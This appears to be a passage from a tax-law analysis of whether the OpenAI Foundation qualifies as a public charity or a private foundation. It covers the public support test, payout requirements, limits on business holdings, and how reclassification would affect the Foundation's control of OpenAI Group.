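No prominent critic seems to have argued that OpenAI failed the test, and no publicly known complaint to the IRS or a state attorney general challenges its classification. The closest is a 39-page complaint that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, sent to the IRS in July 2025. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, it alleged that insiders could gain more than $20 billion from changes to OpenAI's equity. It accused OpenAI of "excess-benefit transactions", in which insiders get more from a charity than they give in return. The tax on those transactions, under section 4958 of the tax code, applies to public charities but not to private foundations, which have stricter rules of their own, so that part of the complaint only makes sense if OpenAI is a public charity.

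An early failure of the public support test would still matter today. A private foundation can't become a public charity again just by passing the test in a later year. Under section 507 of the code, it has to notify the IRS in advance and then operate as a public charity for 60 months. If OpenAI had become a private foundation in 2020, it would not have regained public charity status just by having high public support percentages since then.

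But this would be hard to prove. The IRS would have to show that donors had earmarked enough of the money that came through intermediaries to bring OpenAI's public support below one-third, and that OpenAI also failed the facts-and-circumstances test.

### The October 2025 restructuring

In the restructuring, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the equity, then worth about $130 billion, and rights to more shares. After it was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, some commentators speculated that it was now a private foundation. The name doesn't affect whether it is one, since many public charities call themselves foundations.

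Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA, disagrees with those commentators. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, she concludes that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. She also considers what would happen if it were reclassified, and criticises some of the current rules for both public charities and private foundations.

The public support test gives good grounds for her conclusion. It measures the support a charity receives, not the assets it owns, so a charity can hold $130 billion in shares and still pass, depending on how it got them. The nonprofit had controlled the company since 2019 and had a claim on its profits above the limits on investors' returns. If it exchanged those rights for shares, the shares weren't a gift, and any gain would be a capital gain, which the test leaves out of the fraction.

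If the company had donated the shares, a single donor subject to the 2 percent cap would have supplied almost all of OpenAI's support over five years, and OpenAI's public support percentage would have been about 2.

The New York Times, which obtained the Foundation's return for 2025, describes it as "not private", according to the extract on Slashdot.

### A private foundation in all but name?

Most of the critics are nonprofit leaders whose main concern is accountability. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition of more than 60 organisations, asks whether the OpenAI Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, objects that a body with $130 billion can call itself a foundation without having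 to distribute any of the money. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity compares the OpenAI Foundation to a corporate social responsibility programme.

Their objection is roughly that OpenAI is legally a public charity, but the rules for public charities are too weak for an organisation like it. None of them says that OpenAI calculated its public support incorrectly.

They have a point about the purpose of the public support test. A charity that depends on many donors has to keep them satisfied, which gives the public some influence over it. Congress subjects private foundations to stricter rules partly for that reason. The OpenAI Foundation has had little need for donors lately. It received almost no contributions in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and nearly all its wealth is now a stake in one company. In that respect it looks like a typical private foundation set up by a business founder.

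A donor or the donor's family often controls a private foundation, whereas OpenAI's large early donors do not control the OpenAI Foundation. But the Foundation's board is not very independent of the company. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that all but one of the directors also have a vote on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasts this with the conversions of California's health insurers to for-profit companies in the 1990s, which created separately governed foundations.

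OpenAI says its founders deliberately chose to make it a public charity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that they believed "a public charity would be the most effective vehicle" for its mission. The letter defended the planned restructuring and was written almost ten years after the founding, so it is weak evidence of what the founders were thinking in 2015. They may have been choosing between a charity and a company, without thinking much about whether the charity would be a public charity or a private foundation.

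The nonprofit's public charity status became important in 2019, when OpenAI created a company with outside investors and kept control of it. A private foundation would have had difficulty doing that because of the limit on its business holdings.

### What the Foundation would have to pay out

A private foundation has to spend about 5 percent of the value of its investment assets on grants and other charitable work each year, and it has until the end of the following year to spend it. If it misses that deadline, it owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, and 100 percent if it still doesn't spend the money.

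A 5 percent annual payout would be $6.5 billion on a $130 billion stake, or $8.35 billion on the $167 billion that the Foundation reported for the end of 2025. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025. Its grantmaking has grown considerably since then. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that it approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion approved is less than a sixth of $6.5 billion.

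To meet the requirement, the Foundation would have to sell shares to raise that much or give shares to other charities. If it sold or gave away 5 percent of its holding every year, its 26 percent stake would fall below 20 percent in the sixth year and to about 15.6 percent after ten years, even if OpenAI issued no new shares.

The 1.39 percent tax on investment income, including capital gains, would be small by comparison. If the Foundation sold $6.5 billion in shares that had cost it almost nothing, it would owe about $90 million. It would owe no tax on shares it gave directly to other charities as part of its required payout.

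### Dealing with insiders

A private foundation generally cannot buy from, sell to or lend to its insiders, even on terms that favour the foundation. Insiders include its directors, its large donors and their families, and any company in which these people together hold more than 35 percent of the votes. The foundation can still pay insiders reasonable salaries for professional work. But a public charity can do business with its insiders as long as they don't get more than fair value.

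Besides the Foundation's own contracts, the ban would cover many deals between insiders and companies the Foundation controls, so OpenAI Group would have to check its dealings with the Foundation's directors and their businesses. Inside Philanthropy says that Altman has investments in about 400 other companies, but only those above the 35 percent threshold would count as insiders.

### The limit on business holdings

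A private foundation and its insiders can together hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. The Foundation's 26 percent stake appears to exceed that limit by six percentage points, an excess worth $30 billion at the October 2025 valuation. The first tax on excess holdings is 10 percent of their value, or $3 billion, and a foundation that still doesn't dispose of them owes 200 percent.

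Selling six percent of the company would probably not be enough, though. Treasury's regulation measures voting stock by its power to elect directors. In the regulation's example, a foundation owns a fifth of a class of shares that elects three of a company's eight directors, so it holds 7.5 percent of the voting stock, however much of the company's value those shares represent. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group. By the same reasoning, it holds close to 100 percent of the voting stock and could comply only by giving up most of its power over the board.

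The Foundation might not have to give up the money. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated outsiders control the company, so the Foundation could keep a 26 percent stake if it gave up control and its insiders held few shares. It could also keep nonvoting shares, as long as its insiders had no more than 20 percent of the votes.

It might have time to arrange this. The tax code gives a foundation five years to dispose of excess holdings it didn't buy, and the IRS can grant five more in unusual cases. It is less clear how that period would apply to a charity that already held the shares when it became a private foundation.

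This limit helps explain why the US has nothing quite like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Danish charity that controls a large drug company. In 2018, Congress created an exception for a foundation that owns all of a company's voting stock and receives all its profits. The OpenAI Foundation could not use this exception because OpenAI Group has other shareholders.

### Could the stake count as part of the mission?

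The most useful exception for OpenAI would be the one that frees a "functionally related" business from the 20 percent limit. A business is functionally related if its work contributes substantially to the foundation's charitable purpose, apart from the money it makes.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation. If that mission involves developing advanced AI safely, a company that does so is plausibly related to it. The wording on OpenAI's 2023 return would have particularly helped this argument, because it gave the mission as building AI that safely benefits humanity. The 2024 return gives the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

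But the 2023 wording also said that OpenAI would build this AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which is hard to reconcile with a business that had about $50 billion in annualized revenue in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. The IRS can consider whether a business is larger than its charitable purpose requires. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, has also defended the structure by arguing that a more successful company will give the Foundation more to spend on philanthropy, but a business doesn't qualify for this exception just because it funds charity.

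Another exception covers program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly to advance its charitable purpose. Making money can't be a significant purpose of such an investment, so Taylor's argument is an even bigger problem for using this exception.

Both exceptions also remove the asset from the calculation of the 5 percent payout. This leaves critics with an awkward choice:

| Status of the Foundation and its stake | Required payout on $130bn | Can it keep control of OpenAI? |
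|---|---|---|
| Public charity | None | Yes |
| Private foundation, stake is part of the mission | None | Yes |
| Private foundation, stake is an ordinary investment | About $6.5bn a year | Probably not |

Reclassification as a private foundation would force the Foundation to make much larger grants only if its stake in OpenAI were an ordinary investment. In that case, it would probably also have to give up control of the company.

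How bad that would be depends on how valuable the control is. Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, considered it valuable in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). For example, the Foundation can stop the release of a model on safety grounds. The group called the final agreement a substantial improvement. But by September, Not For Private Gain (2026) saw early signs that the nonprofit was not overseeing the company as closely as the agreements were meant to ensure, and thought it might lack the staff to do so.

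Giving up control that the Foundation barely uses might be a good trade for a critic who mainly wants money for charity, but it would be a very bad one for a critic who wants a charity to be able to stop an unsafe model. A law requiring large public charities to make a minimum payout would avoid this choice, because it could leave the limit on business holdings unchanged.

### The test for 2026

The Foundation could still become a private foundation even if no one challenges its past returns. The calculation for 2026 will cover 2022 to 2026. Of the known contributions in that period, $5.02 million came in 2023 and $6,044 came in the other two years with published figures.

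If the 2023 money counts in full and no new gifts arrive, the Foundation's public support will be about $5.03 million. That would be less than a third of its total support if its interest, dividends and similar income over the five years exceeded about $10 million. If that income exceeded about $45 million, public support would be under 10 percent of the total, and the Foundation could not use the facts-and-circumstances test either. It had received only about $1 million of such income by the end of 2024.

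The table shows how different kinds of money in 2025 and 2026 would affect the result. Each row starts from that $5.03 million in gifts and $1 million in income.

| Added in 2025 and 2026 | Total support | Public support | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.03m | $5.03m | 83.4 |
| $1bn in gains from selling shares | $6.03m | $5.03m | 83.4 |
| $20m in interest and dividends | $26.03m | $5.03m | 19.3 |
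| $50m in interest and dividends | $56.03m | $5.03m | 9.0 |
| $50m gift from OpenAI Group | $56.03m | $6.15m | 11.0 |
| $50m grant from a publicly supported charity | $56.03m | $55.03m | 98.2 |

All of these figures depend on the 2023 gifts. If those gifts came from one donor subject to the cap, the percentage in the first row would be about 2%.

So the Foundation's public support percentage could depend heavily on where its recent cash came from. It started 2025 with about $14 million and awarded $41 million in grants that year, then paid out hundreds of millions in 2026. The source of the extra money is not publicly clear. If the Foundation sold shares and spent the proceeds quickly, the effect on its percentage would be small. If the company donated the money, $11 million would bring the percentage below a third. The Foundation probably couldn't exclude such a gift as an unusual grant,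 because a company it controls is not a disinterested donor.

Share sales could also cause trouble indirectly, because the proceeds would earn interest. At 4 percent, an average balance of $225 million held for one year would earn $9 million, about all the room the Foundation has left. A balance of about $1.1 billion would earn enough to bring the Foundation below 10 percent. A stock market listing would make large sales easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it would be the first time a 501(c)(3) charity had taken a company it controls public.

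If the result were between 10 percent and a third, the Foundation would have to show that it was still trying to raise money from the public. That would be difficult for the country's richest charity. Its board does include people with relevant expertise, such as a former head of the Gates Foundation and a professor of machine learning. But Treasury treats a charity with a lot of investment income more favorably if the public or a government originally contributed its endowment, and most of the Foundation's wealth comes from the growth of a business.

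If the Foundation passes the public support test on its 2025 figures, it would remain a public charity through 2026 under the two-year rule. It would become a private foundation in 2027 only if it failed the test in both 2026 and 2027. Passing becomes harder in 2028, when the 2023 gifts drop out of the calculation. Without new contributions, the Foundation would then have almost no public support.

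To keep public support above a third of its total support, the Foundation needs at least one dollar of countable gifts for every two dollars of investment income. This creates a problem for another of the critics' proposals, Eyes on OpenAI's call for the Foundation to diversify in case the value of AI companies collapses. If the Foundation moved $10 billion into investments that paid 3 percent a year, it would receive $300 million a year and need about $150 million a year in countable gifts. OpenAI shares that pay no dividend add no investment income, so the public support test gives the Foundation a reason to keep nearly all its wealth in one company.
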